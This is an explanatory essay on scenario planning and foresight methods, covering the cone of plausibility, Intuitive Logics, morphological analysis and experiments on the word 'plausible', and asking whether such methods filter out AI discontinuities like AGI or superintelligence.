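# Do plausibility filters in structured foresight exclude AI discontinuities?

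## What is a plausibility filter, and what counts as a discontinuity?

In 2023 British officials drew up five scenarios to help policymakers plan for artificial intelligence (AI) in 2030. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2024) lists superintelligence separately from those five, as a "wildcard" considered possible but not likely by 2030. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds the best humans across most or all cognitive tasks.

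The exercise belongs to structured foresight, the organised study of possible futures by set steps. Governments, armies and large companies use it when a decision has to hold for ten or thirty years, too far ahead for reliable forecasts. It often begins with horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of change. The foresight guide of RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, has analysts work through a standard checklist of trends and driving forces so that they search beyond the usual places. Their findings feed into scenario planning. *The Use of Scenarios* (Kahn and Wiener, 1967) describes a scenario as a detailed but hypothetical chain of events that could plausibly end in some situation of interest. A scenario is an aid to thinking rather than a prediction.

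Structured foresight usually produces a baseline, the future expected if present trends continue, and a few alternatives defined relative to it. Planners include only alternatives they judge plausible. They list high-impact futures that seem possible but unlikely separately as wild cards, or leave them out. A plausibility filter is any formal or informal step at which someone excludes a future because they judge it not plausible enough.

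Planners can't prepare for everything, so some filter of this kind is unavoidable. It can lead to a miss, where planners leave out a break that then happens, or a false alarm, where they plan for a break that never comes.

### The cone of plausibility

The standard picture of the filter comes from the US Army. In November 1986 the Army's chief of staff ordered a long-range plan, extending to 2020, for where to station its forces. Charles Taylor, a futurist at the Army War College, had to supply the scenarios. *Alternative World Scenarios for Strategic Planning* (Taylor, 1988) places them inside a cone, an idea Taylor credits to two officers on the project, Stephen Rutz and Robert McEldowney. The cone's narrow end is the present, and it widens with time because planners know less about 2020 than about next year.

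To sit inside the cone, a scenario has to follow by cause and effect from today's trends, so that a planner can trace it forward to 2020 and back again. Taylor put four scenarios there: an isolationist America, America as world peacekeeper, a world of resurgent nationalism, and a "muted" version of the existing rivalry between two superpowers. They differ less than their titles suggest, because the revised edition, *Alternative World Scenarios for a New Order of Nations* (Taylor, 1993), builds them all from the same four statements, none of which concerns technology. Each statement has two settings. American leaders favour either welfare or defence. Industry either can or cannot expand quickly for a war. Other countries either let nationalism shut American forces out or set it aside for growth. Towns near bases either welcome the military or resist it. These settings allow sixteen combinations,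 of which Taylor keeps four.

The wild cards outside the cone in the 1988 diagram are a major war, a major natural disaster, a worldwide depression, and "USSR becomes a democracy". Taylor calls them implausible from today's perspective. His guidelines require scenarios to be free of "disruptive, aberrant, catastrophic, and anomalous events". A list of shared assumptions also rules out any scientific or technological breakthrough that would let one nation intimidate all the others, which is the closest the document comes to the kind of discontinuity some people now expect from AI.

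Taylor gave two reasons for the exclusions without distinguishing between them. One was that the events were implausible. The other, which he attached to the guideline itself, was that they would destroy the scenarios' usefulness for long-range planning. An army cannot easily choose its bases around a depression that may come in any year or in none. This practical reason would apply even to an event that everyone thought quite likely.

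The cone still allows some breaks. In *Creating Strategic Visions* (Taylor, 1990), the trends inside it may bend, merge or stop altogether. If a wild card happens, it will "penetrate the cone", in the words of the 1993 edition, and planners must then suspend their scenarios until they can find a new baseline. By that edition, the rule against disruptive events was labelled "optional".

The 1988 tables list the Soviet Union as a large nuclear power in 2020, but it dissolved in December 1991. A Harvard panel that included Joseph Nye and Ernest May had reviewed the scenarios and found them plausible. Taylor's diagram, published in October 1990, eleven months after the Berlin Wall opened, still has a democratic USSR outside the cone, although the accompanying text mentions the democratization of the Soviet bloc.

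Taylor later maintained that the 1988 scenarios had taken many of the changes into account, including the decline of the superpowers and Eastern Europe's turn toward democracy. The 1988 text partly supports this. In it, the Soviet Union falls below the first rank of powers and is preoccupied with its own economy, and alliances such as the Warsaw Pact weaken. He had the direction about right, but none of the four scenarios includes the end of the Soviet state.

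### Possible, plausible, probable

The same case illustrates the difference between "probable", "plausible" and "possible", which people often use loosely. An American planner in 1988 would have thought it probable that the Soviet Union would survive to 2020, and could have put a number on that chance. A Soviet Union with younger leaders, busy with trade and less of a military threat, was plausible, because Taylor could tell a connected story that led there from current trends and informed people accepted it. A democratic Soviet Union was only possible. It was consistent with logic and the laws of nature, but the planners had no story of how it would come about that they were willing to believe.

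Plausibility is the hardest of the three to define because practitioners apply different tests. Taylor took it to mean a logical progression from the present. The Government Office for Science counted a scenario as plausible when the experts it consulted generally felt that it could happen. Wiek and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, ask for enough evidence to consider a scenario "occurrable".

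How a plausibility filter treats abrupt change depends heavily on the test it uses. A rule that every future must grow out of existing trends disfavours breaks almost by definition. A poll of experts disfavours whatever only a minority believes, but may admit a dramatic break if that minority is large. A requirement for evidence disfavours developments that have left no trace yet.

People may also not separate "plausible" from "probable" in practice. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, consider some of the field's long-accepted distinctions unproductive and try to soften them. Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, worries that if participants hear "plausible" and think "probable", replacing one word with the other will not stretch their thinking. A plausibility filter would then act as an unstated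 probability cut-off.

Kahn and Wiener called plausibility a great virtue in a scenario and advised analysts to aim for it. But they warned against considering only the most conventional or probable cases, because many real sequences of events seem plausible now only because they happened.

### What makes a change discontinuous

A discontinuity is a break from the earlier trend. That trend may itself be fast, which people often overlook when they discuss technology.

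Moore's law is the obvious example. It is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. By the figures that the Government Office for Science reproduces, a microprocessor held roughly 2,000 transistors around 1970 and roughly 40 billion around 2020, a twenty-million-fold increase. Steady doubling follows the formula

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

where N₀ is the starting number, t the years elapsed and T the doubling time. Twenty-million-fold growth in fifty years gives a T of about 2.1 years. Some decades ran faster than others, but on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, the points lie near a straight line. The change was enormous, and it was continuous in the sense that matters here.

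A discontinuity would appear as a sudden jump off that line or a lasting change in its slope, say from doubling every two years to doubling every six months. How big the jump must be to count is a matter of convention. The choice of measure also matters, since a new method can cause a leap on one measure and barely change another. The same British report credits deep learning in 2012 and the transformer architecture (the design behind today's language models) in 2017 with "step changes" in AI capability. The phrase suggests discontinuities, but establishing them would take a record of the earlier trend long enough to show what ordinary progress looked like.

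Surprise differs from discontinuity because it depends on the observer. Someone in 1980 who assumed that the next decade would add as many transistors to a chip as the last one had would have made a forecast for 1990 that was about sixteen times too low. That person might well have called the result a revolution, although transistor counts had only kept doubling. Conversely, the arrival of Europe's single currency was a sharp break in monetary affairs, but it surprised nobody who followed the news, because governments had fixed the timetable by treaty years in advance.

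The literature does not always distinguish breaks from fast growth that few people were following. Van Notten (2005), in *Writing on the Wall*, a doctoral thesis on scenario practice, lists the collapse of communism, the single currency and mobile telecommunication together as changes that few Europeans would have predicted 25 years earlier. The collapse of communism is a break by any definition, but the spread of mobile phones may have been fast growth.

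Temporary shocks also need separate treatment. *Global Discontinuity* (2023), a critique of large-scale environmental scenarios, defines a discontinuity as a significant shift in a system's structure and dynamics, excluding disturbances after which the system returns to its old path. On that definition, a recession that permanently lowers growth may be a discontinuity, but one followed by full recovery is not. The paper treats anticipation as affecting how much a discontinuity matters, so a break that everyone expected still counts as one. Wild cards, by contrast, are defined by what planners expect. One of Taylor's natural disasters could therefore be a wild card without changing the long-run trend.

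### Three claims that need different evidence

The charge that plausibility filters exclude AI discontinuities combines three claims: foresight methods leave out discontinuous futures, some of those futures later came true, and the filter, rather than ignorance, caused the omission. Each claim could be true even if the next is false.

Published scenario work is enough to show whether the methods drop discontinuous futures, and it gives critics a fair amount of evidence that they do. Raskin and Swart (2020), in *Excluded futures*, find that global scenario assessments for climate, biodiversity and energy policy tend to keep to futures that unfold gradually from current trends, which they call "continuity bias". *Global Discontinuity* notes that the UN climate panel's emissions scenarios of 2000 explicitly left out "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios found in the literature. Van Notten likewise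 concluded that scenario studies do not routinely consider discontinuity, though in theory they are a means of doing so. Most of these judgments concern environmental and public-policy work and come from people who want the practice to change. *Global Discontinuity* concedes, after two reviewers raised the point, that business and military scenarios may give surprises more room. Taylor's guidelines suggest that the military did not always do so.

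The historical record can show how often planners wrongly discarded futures, but only if it includes the discarded futures that never happened. A list of famous surprises leaves out these wild cards, so it can't give an error rate. For example, Taylor's cone seems to have missed the Soviet collapse, but Taylor also excluded a war between the major powers, and no such war occurred before 2020.

Blaming the filter is the hardest claim to support, because it requires that somebody thought of the future in question and then set it aside as implausible. Dated documents can show this, and so can experiments that give people the same information and vary only whether they are asked for plausible futures. Taylor's diagram is unusually good documentary evidence because it names a democratic USSR and places it outside the cone. However, the USSR disappeared in 1991, and the diagram does not mention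 that possibility, so ignorance could still explain the omission.

Foresight teams may omit discontinuities for reasons other than ignorance or a plausibility filter. *Global Discontinuity* attributes the neglect of breaks partly to governments, which must agree on a text and avoid awkward futures, and partly to mathematical models fitted to past data, which cannot represent a change of structure. If a team omits a future because ministers dislike it or the software cannot compute it, that future has not failed a plausibility test, and a better test would not bring it back. The writers of the British scenarios plainly knew of superintelligence and set it apart as unlikely, but their horizon is 2030, so nobody can use that date to call the decision a miss before then.

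## At which steps can a foresight method discard a future?

British officials set superintelligence aside in a published list. Readers can rarely see so easily where a scenario project dropped a future, because the people running it can do so at many points, from before the first workshop to after the report is finished.

Many scenario builders use Intuitive Logics, a workshop method that Pierre Wack created at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in the 1970s. Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, complain that it has swept the field so thoroughly that most practitioners do not realise it is one of more than two dozen techniques. Derbyshire sets out its eight stages, following a textbook by Cairns and Wright:

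1. Participants agree on a question, the "focal issue", and a time horizon.
2. They list the driving forces that bear on it.
3. They group the forces into clusters and draw arrows of cause and effect, so that each cluster leads to one outcome, such as the number of deaths from coronavirus.
4. For each cluster they describe "the two most extreme, yet still plausible" outcomes within the horizon.
5. They rank the clusters by uncertainty and by impact on the focal issue, and keep the top two.
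6. They cross those two to make a two-by-two grid, with one scenario in each square.
7. They add descriptive details to each square.
8. They write up each square as a story that explains how the outcomes came about.

The explicit instruction to stay plausible comes at stage 4, but participants can drop a discontinuity at almost every other stage too, often without discussing whether it is plausible.

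### Scope, time horizon and baseline

Whoever chooses the focal issue largely decides what participants will talk about. Derbyshire ran one exercise on further waves of coronavirus and another on the British housing market. A housing group could produce four careful scenarios without mentioning AI, even though nobody had judged an AI breakthrough implausible.

The time horizon matters more than it may appear. Suppose, purely for illustration, that some breakthrough has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year if it has not arrived already. The chance that it arrives within T years is

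1 − 0.97^T

which comes to 14% over five years and 53% over twenty-five. A team with the short horizon would probably list the breakthrough as a wild card. A team with the long horizon and exactly the same beliefs ought to build scenarios around it. Long horizons have a cost, though: the story connecting the present to the break gets longer, and readers have more links to doubt.

Intuitive Logics has no separate baseline stage, but many other foresight projects start from a baseline. Bishop and colleagues call it the most plausible scenario, arguing that surprises will change only some aspects of the future. They also repeat Herman Kahn's saying, "The most likely future isn't." The two remarks are compatible. If a baseline extends twenty independent trends, each with a 90% chance of continuing, the chance that all twenty continue is only 12% (0.9^20), but every other combination of outcomes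 is less likely.

A team can discard a break here by choosing which trend to extend and in what form. If an analyst extends a steadily doubling quantity along a straight line, continued doubling looks like a radical alternative that a colleague has to defend. Analysts can also add a break deliberately, but only if somebody has thought of the event that would cause it. In trend impact analysis, a technique invented by Ted Gordon, they pick an event and estimate when the trend would first leave its old path, when the deviation would peak and when it would settle.

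Bishop and colleagues also give futurists a reason for restraint. They thought the world of their day was more like the 1950s than futurists had expected, despite nuclear power, spaceflight, mobile phones and the internet.

### From driving forces to axes

Participants who list driving forces at stage 2 draw partly on horizon scanning and partly on memory. Rowe, Wright and Derbyshire (2017), in *Enhancing horizon scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios*, warn that recent experience influences which forces participants choose and can lead to scenarios that are easy to imagine and unsurprising. They add that scanners tend to keep or discard information according to what they already believe. A scanner who considers AI overhyped may dismiss a striking result as publicity and not pass it on to the workshop.

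At stage 4, participants must go as far as they can, stopping where they no longer believe the result. Advocates of the method prefer plausibility to probability because they think probabilities tie people to past events and present knowledge. Derbyshire doubts that the switch helps much, citing research in which scenario participants judged plausibility by "what has gone on before". Derbyshire also tested the wording in an experiment.

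The later stages keep whatever limits participants set on the range of outcomes. Suppose a group studying the pandemic settles on 100,000 further deaths as the high end. In stages 5 to 8, the group only selects, combines and describes the extremes it has already set, so none of the four scenarios will include 300,000 further deaths.

Structural change is also hard to include, because participants use the same cause-and-effect diagram for the high and low outcomes. They can make deaths rise or fall through the causal links already in the diagram. If the links themselves change, so that an old cause stops mattering or a new one takes over, the change doesn't fit unless someone redraws the diagram.

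Stage 5 makes the most drastic cut. Ten clusters can form 45 pairs, and participants keep one. Bishop and colleagues find it "devilishly hard" to capture the uncertainties of the future in two dimensions. The other eight clusters may return as details at stage 7, but they no longer determine which scenarios exist.

Ranking by uncertainty works against unlikely breaks in particular. One standard measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no event is its variance, p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the event happens. Variance is highest, at 0.25, when p is one half, and falls to about 0.02 when p is 2%. The same logic applies when workshop participants rank events without calculating anything. If they feel sure that a breakthrough won't happen, as with most wild cards, they have little uncertainty about it and may rank it low however large its impact would be.

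Whether an AI breakthrough is kept depends largely on how participants defined the cluster. People who think a breakthrough unlikely may still rank "How capable will AI be in 2040?" as very uncertain. The breakthrough can then remain as one end of an axis, provided that the group accepted it as plausible at stage 4.

### Deleting combinations

Two axes with two outcomes each give four scenarios, few enough to keep them all. Teams that want more axes can use morphological analysis, in which they list every combination of outcomes and delete those they judge incoherent or implausible. With n axes and k outcomes on each, there are k^n combinations, so five axes give 243 combinations with three outcomes each and 32 with two. The Government Office for Science began with 32 for its AI scenarios, cut them to 13 and then kept five.

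Judging every combination separately is tedious, so analysts can judge pairs of outcomes instead. The table below describes an invented study. One of its outcomes is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks.

| Axis | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability | Gradual gains | AGI |
| AI regulation | Light | Strict |
| Public opinion of AI | Supportive | Hostile |
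| Computing power | Cheap | Scarce |
| World trade | Open | Divided |

If the analysts rule out futures that combine AGI with strict regulation, the other three axes can still vary, so they delete 2^3 = 8 of the 32 combinations, or a quarter. In general, with n axes and k outcomes on each, ruling out one pair of outcomes deletes k^(n−2) combinations. With five axes and three outcomes on each, that is 27 of 243.

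A few such rulings can eliminate most of the combinations. The five axes produce 40 pairs of ends. Each combination contains ten of those pairs and survives only if the analysts accept all ten. If they rejected four of the 40 pairs at random, nine or ten of the 32 combinations would remain on average.

Analysts can also delete an outcome without ever voting on whether it is plausible. AGI appears in 16 of the 32 combinations. Suppose the analysts strike out AGI with strict regulation, because strict rules would have slowed the research. They also strike out AGI with light regulation, because no government would leave such a technology alone. Each ruling is defensible and removes eight combinations, so together they remove all 16 and leave only scenarios with gradual gains.

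The loss is harder to spot when the rulings involve three axes. Suppose the analysts strike out these pairs:

- AGI with strict regulation, for the same reason as before
- AGI with a supportive public, because people would be alarmed
- light regulation with a hostile public, because elected governments would give way

AGI is now possible only with light regulation and a hostile public, and the analysts have ruled out that pair. None of the 12 remaining combinations includes AGI, even though the ruling against that pair did not concern AGI.

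Part of the problem is that each axis allows only its two extremes. Many people would find it easier to believe that AGI might arrive under moderate regulation, but the analysts could not include that scenario.

Deleting scenarios is still often right, because some combinations are contradictory and 32 scenarios are too many for a minister to read. But analysts can easily mistake an unlikely future for a contradictory one. Bishop and colleagues describe MORPHOL, a program by the French futurist Michel Godet, in which users enter both exclusions for impossible combinations and preferences for more likely ones. A team that relies on the preferences is selecting partly by probability, even if it calls the remaining scenarios plausible.

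### Experts, drafters and readers

Some teams ask experts to choose among the surviving combinations, and the result can depend on how the team combines their judgments. If seven of ten experts rate an AGI scenario's plausibility 1 out of 5 and three rate it 5, its average is 2.2. A slow-growth scenario that all ten rate 3 would rank higher, although nobody finds it especially convincing. That may well be the right result, since the doubts of seven experts are evidence too. But a team that reports only the averages leaves out the experts' sharp disagreement about the AGI scenario, which a planner might want to know about.

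Discussion may further reduce the set of futures. Ilmola-Sheppard and Kuusi (2013), in *Information filters as one of the means of managing strategic fit*, hypothesise that people filter out more controversial information in face-to-face groups than in an anonymous online process, partly because anonymous contributors risk less damage to their reputation and have less need to justify what they say. They also expect repeated rounds of review to reduce variety. They used four case studies and describe the testing as preliminary, so the size of any effect is uncertain.

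Kahn's case for plausibility is strongest at stage 8, when somebody has to write the story. Kahn and Wiener argued that to seem plausible to analysts and policymakers, a scenario must start from a reasonable version of the present, and the people in it must behave as those readers expect decision-makers to behave. Whether a scenario seems plausible therefore depends on the audience as well as on the future it describes. Kahn and Wiener knew of critics who thought that only a paranoid personality could conceive of many military scenarios. Officials who react that way are unlikely to use even a sound scenario.

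The same requirement gives scenario writers a reason to make a discontinuity less drastic. A writer who doesn't know how an AI breakthrough would happen or how leaders would respond can make the story easier to believe by turning the breakthrough into "much better AI". The result may be the kind of conventional scenario that Kahn and Wiener warned against.

A writer can also start from the end. Bishop and colleagues tell how John Anderson of NASA had engineers imagine a one-day mission to Jupiter, a trip that would take months with existing rockets. Once the engineers got over the "giggle factor", they worked backward to the technologies the mission would need. They could learn from the mission without first finding it plausible.

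Decision-makers can still discard a scenario after it is published. Rowe and colleagues note that an organisation may concentrate on the scenario it prefers or considers most likely. A report with one radical scenario in four may then affect policy no more than a report with none. Rowe and colleagues also relay the management scholar Henry Mintzberg's criticism that scenarios encourage managers to wait for the events they have already imagined and leave them less able to recognise others.

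### Ansoff's three filters

Igor Ansoff, a pioneer of corporate strategy research, studied how organisations lose early and ambiguous signs of change, or "weak signals". Ilmola and Kuusi (2006), in *Filters of weak signals hinder foresight*, summarise the account Ansoff gave in a 1984 book. Information has to pass through three filters before managers act on it:

- The surveillance filter consists of the methods an organisation uses to collect and analyse information.
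- The mentality filter consists of the mental models with which people interpret it. They tend to reject what does not fit.
- The power filter operates when a signal threatens the existing order. Managers who would lose importance if the change were real try to neglect or delay the news.

Ansoff was thinking of company strategy, not scenario workshops, but his filters correspond fairly well to the steps of a scenario project. The match in the table is approximate, and most steps can involve more than one filter.

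| Step | Main filter | Record a team could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and time horizon | Surveillance | Terms of reference |
| Horizon scanning | Surveillance, then mentality | Signals accepted and rejected |
| Baseline | Mentality | Trends and data used |
| Ends of each axis | Mentality | Values proposed and dropped |
| Choice of axes | Mentality | Ranking of clusters |
| Deletion of combinations | Mentality | Excluded pairs, with reasons |
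| Expert vote | Mentality | Individual scores |
| Drafting | Mentality and power | Earlier drafts |
| Use by decision-makers | Power | Minutes of decisions |

Of the three, the mentality filter is closest to a plausibility filter. An organisation can't judge the plausibility of a signal that its surveillance never picks up, and a manager who buries an unwelcome finding may consider it plausible. The mentality and power filters overlap, however, because Ilmola and Kuusi also count the mental models of influential people as part of the power filter. For example, a director may sincerely find a future absurd partly because it would make their own department redundant.

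New technologies are especially vulnerable to these filters. Ilmola and Kuusi draw on work by Debackere and Rappa, who suggest that a new technological field typically starts with a few champions who struggle to get funding and whose peers don't share their enthusiasm. Some carry on without their managers' full knowledge, which is known as bootlegging. Then opinion shifts fairly quickly and others rush in. A foresight team that polls established experts during the bootlegging years will mostly hear from sceptics, however well it runs the poll.

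### Explicit and implicit filters

Ilmola-Sheppard and Kuusi note that filters may be explicit or implicit. An explicit filter is a stated rule or decision, for example in a list of excluded pairs, a vote or a list of wild cards. A filter is implicit when a participant keeps an odd idea private or a drafter tones down a sentence. Ilmola and Kuusi think that much filtering in organisations, perhaps most of it, happens without an explicit process. This estimate is hard to check because, as they also observe, people very seldom record information about weak signals while filtering them.

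This makes it hard to tell how often plausibility judgements remove discontinuities. Researchers can count the deletions in a morphological analysis but not the ideas that participants never mentioned. Formal methods may therefore appear to remove the most discontinuities only because their users keep better records. Missing records can also lead critics to blame the filter for omitting a future that no participant had thought of.

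Even with a complete record, readers have to work out which futures were discarded. In the example with three axes, the analysts' notes would list three modest rulings about AGI, regulation and public opinion. A reader would have to check the combinations to discover that no scenario with AGI was left.

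## Does asking for plausible futures narrow what people consider?

Few scenario teams record the ideas that participants keep to themselves. Experimenters can get around this by giving different people the same material, changing one word of the instructions and comparing the answers. Derbyshire and four colleagues did this in September 2021 with the words "probable", "plausible" and "surprising", testing the stage of Intuitive Logics at which participants set the high and low ends of an outcome.

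### Changing one word

The 264 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All were native English speakers with a degree or an equivalent qualification, and each received £3 for about twenty minutes. After a short training session, they considered two subjects, deaths from COVID-19 in England and house prices in the UK.

For each topic, participants studied a diagram of causes. In the one on deaths, arrows led from vaccine protection and social contact, through infections and hospital admissions, to the number of deaths. Participants also saw the latest monthly figures, which were 2,989 deaths and a median house price of £264,244 for August 2021. Two more diagrams showed how the same causes could raise or lower the figure. Participants then gave a high and a low value for deaths in February 2022 and for house prices in August 2022.

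A third of them, 88 people, had to give "probable" values, another third "plausible" values and the rest "surprising" ones. Each person saw a simple diagram for one subject and a more complex one for the other, so the experiment had a 3 × 2 design: three words and two levels of complexity. The researchers' main measure was the range, meaning the high value minus the low value. The average ranges were:

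| Word in the instructions | House prices, simple diagram | House prices, complex diagram | Deaths, simple diagram | Deaths, complex diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | £66,413 | £85,378 | 5,123 | 5,172 |
| Plausible | £100,123 | £82,857 | 4,032 | 10,739 |
| Surprising | £174,251 | £212,619 | 39,935 | 10,120 |

Complexity made no significant difference overall, so the researchers compared the words across both kinds of diagram. The next table gives each difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

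| Comparison of ranges | House prices | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| "Surprising" wider than "probable" | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| "Surprising" wider than "plausible" | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| "Plausible" wider than "probable" | 0.27 | 0.19 (not significant) |

The house prices are easier to interpret. Averaged over the two diagrams, the "probable" values ran from 12% below the current price to 16% above it, the "plausible" values from 16% below to 19% above, and the "surprising" values from 28% below to 46% above. Replacing "probable" with "plausible" therefore widened the range only about an eighth as much as replacing it with "surprising" did.

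These percentages assume that the high and low columns in the published tables hold the estimates themselves, although the tables label them as distances from the current figure. This assumption appears to be right, because subtracting the low column from the high one gives the stated range in almost every row. If the columns held distances above and below the current figure, the range would be their sum.

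### How much the experiment can support

According to the paper's abstract, the "probable" and "plausible" values did not differ significantly, which is true for deaths but not for house prices. For house prices, the researchers' own test found a wider range under "plausible" (p = 0.039, where p is the chance of a gap at least this large if the words made no difference). The p-values appear to come from one-tailed tests, which count only gaps in the predicted direction. This is defensible because Derbyshire's team had predicted the direction, but a two-tailed test would give about 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

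A non-significant result on the stricter, two-tailed test would not show that people treat the two words as the same. With 88 people per word, that test would miss a true difference of the estimated size (d = 0.27) more than half the time. The estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.03 to 0.57, so the data fit both no difference and a moderate one. In the first table, "plausible" gave a wider range than "probable" in two of the four columns and a narrower one in the other two.

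The deaths data are much noisier. With the "surprising" wording and the simple diagram, the average range was 39,935 and the standard deviation, which measures the spread of individual answers, was 124,269. About 44 people answered, so a single guess of 800,000 deaths would have added about 18,000 to the average. With the complex diagram, "surprising" produced no wider ranges than "plausible". The evidence that "surprising" widens estimates is therefore good for house prices but fairly weak for deaths, where a two-tailed comparison with "plausible" gives a p-value of about 0.06.

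It is also unclear whether the word "plausible" narrowed anything. No group was asked for just "a high value" and "a low value", without an adjective, so there is no neutral range to compare with. Perhaps "plausible" left people's natural range unchanged and "surprising" widened it, since a person asked for a surprising house price can hardly name one close to today's.

The wording also differed from that in Cairns and Wright's textbook, where they ask for the most extreme outcomes that are still plausible. Participants had to give "a plausible high value", so someone who thought anything up to £400,000 plausible could reasonably have answered £310,000. An experiment using the textbook's wording might produce wider ranges.

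After making their estimates, participants rated how well eleven statements fitted the word in their instructions. The ratings only partly support the researchers' conclusion that people understand "probable" and "plausible" similarly. Participants given the word "surprising" treated both as ways of being unsurprising, but those given "plausible" distinguished between them. In the latter group's ratings, "likely to happen" was associated with strong evidence and frequent past occurrence, while a compelling story was associated with coherent causes and the absence of anything to prevent the outcome. This group seems to have known the difference but made little use of it when choosing numbers.

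The experiment contained no question about AI or any other new technology. Participants moved a familiar number up or down over six or twelve months, with the causes already drawn for them. They did not have to imagine a new cause or a change in how the old ones worked. They were also laypeople working alone, whereas scenario workshops usually bring together people who know the subject. The result is relevant to how far apart a group sets the ends of an axis, but it is weak evidence about whether the group would think of a discontinuity or accept one that somebody else proposed.

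### Why there are so few experiments

In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023) trace the shortage of such tests partly to a belief that experiments are unrealistic. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg made the classic objection in 1977 that a laboratory removes the complexity that determines how organisations behave. Derbyshire and colleagues accept that scenario planning, if it works, does so through many steps and a lot of conversation, but they still think single steps are worth testing for effects that might contribute to the whole. Testing the full method properly would require several hundred knowledgeable people, sorted into comparable teams, working on the same problem for days.

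The wider evidence on scenarios is also limited. *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), the European Environment Agency's review of 52 works on how scenarios perform, found little compelling evidence for the benefits that practitioners often claim. Only a few of the studies it covered had tested those claims in a laboratory.

### Do scenarios make people more or less sure?

The earlier experiments tested whether scenarios reduce people's confidence in a single forecast. They did not vary the word "plausible", but the question is related because a planner who is too sure of the baseline will set the alternatives too close to it.

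In Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), MBA students forecast quantities such as a company's market share or profit margin, giving ranges they were 90% sure contained the true value. They gave wider ranges after working with scenarios. Kuhn and Sniezek's *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996) seemed to find the reverse. Its 186 participants read one scenario, two or none, and then forecast a quantity over the next fifty years, such as the world's population or the murder rate in Chicago. Reading any scenario made people more confident in their forecasts, and reading two conflicting ones made them no less confident than reading one.

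The findings conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. Schoemaker measured the width of ranges. Kuhn and Sniezek separated width from confidence, a person's own rating of how good the forecast is, and confidence was the measure that rose with any scenario. Somebody who has just read a detailed account of Chicago's future may feel better informed and still give a wide range. The designs also differed, since Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group that read no scenario, and Schoemaker's students knew more about the quantities they were forecasting.

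Both experiments used students. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) worked with people who would normally attend such workshops, including freight company owners, transport executives and government planners. American transport agencies invited them to judge real proposals for roads, railways and ports over thirty years. Each expert spent the morning in one of three or four scenarios and saw all of them after lunch.

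At a state transport department, experts changed 55% of their 343 judgments during a scenario exercise, altering either the recommendation or their confidence in it. At a seaport, they changed 69% of 285. But the changes cancelled out, and average confidence at the port was 0.811 before and 0.814 after. The study had no control group, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice, so some of the changes may have come from a day of discussion rather than from the scenarios.

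Individual experts became more favourable to a project if it had proved useful in the scenario they worked on, and less favourable if it had not. If a morning spent on a scenario can change experts' advice about a port, then the plausibility filter matters in practice, because futures the organisers have already dropped cannot influence that advice.

Adding an opposite scenario can make people less cautious. In the two experiments of *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, participants made forecasts from one scenario, and some of them also saw a second one pointing the other way. The second scenario made forecasts from the first more extreme and people more confident in them, even though it described a different possible world and should not have mattered. A team that places a radical AI scenario next to a dull one may therefore exaggerate its forecasts from both.

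### When every story seems likely

The psychologist Philip Tetlock documented the opposite error. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes exercises in which specialists judged possible futures of countries such as Canada and Japan, then worked through detailed scenarios for them. This led them to raise the probabilities of too many outcomes. The outcomes were mutually exclusive, so their probabilities should have added up to 1, but the total was higher.

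In an invented example, an analyst gives three rival futures probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. After spending a day on vivid stories about the second and third, the analyst raises them to 0.5 and 0.3 but leaves the first at 0.7, because nothing has made it less believable. The total is now 1.5. Dividing each number by 1.5 restores a total of 1 and gives 0.47, 0.33 and 0.2, so the probability of the third and most exotic future has doubled even though the analyst has learned no new facts.

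Detail is part of the cause. A future with more conditions attached can never be more probable than the same future with fewer, because

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

People often judge a detailed scenario more likely than a simpler one that includes it, an error called the conjunction fallacy. "War in the Gulf closes the shipping lanes and the oil price doubles" may sound likelier than "the oil price doubles", although it is only one of the ways the price could double. Schoemaker thought that scenario planning worked by using this fallacy to offset overconfidence, but nobody can be sure that the two biases will be the same size.

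In Tetlock's exercises, specialists who drew on many ideas ("foxes") inflated their probabilities more than those who relied on one big theory ("hedgehogs"), even though the foxes were usually the better forecasters. Open-minded people may therefore need a filter most. Planners who drop the plausibility test to avoid misses could easily end up with more false alarms, and inventing an absorbing story about an AI breakthrough gives a participant no better evidence for it.

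### What published scenarios contain

Planners do not remove every discontinuity from published scenarios. Van Notten, Sleegers and van Asselt examined 22 scenario studies for *The Future Shocks* (2005), and 11 of them included a discontinuity, according to the European Environment Agency.

The finding that half of the studies included discontinuities fits van Notten's conclusion that discontinuity is not a routine part of scenario work, but it does not fit any claim that the method excludes them. The way a team worked seems to have mattered. Ten of the 11 studies with discontinuities came from what the researchers called an intuitive process, which relied on group discussion and qualitative knowledge, and none came from a computer model. Seven of these 11 studies were meant to raise awareness, and the other four were meant to support decisions. With so few studies, these patterns are only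 suggestive.

In 1999, the staff of a US commission on national security reviewed 20 scenario studies and reached a less favourable verdict. They found that all 20 tended to extend current concerns and rarely explored developments that could produce startling results. At least 11 had used Shell's method or a variant of it. The commission itself still warned of large terrorist attacks on the United States two years before those of September 2001, so reading mostly conventional scenarios did not prevent it from considering other possibilities.

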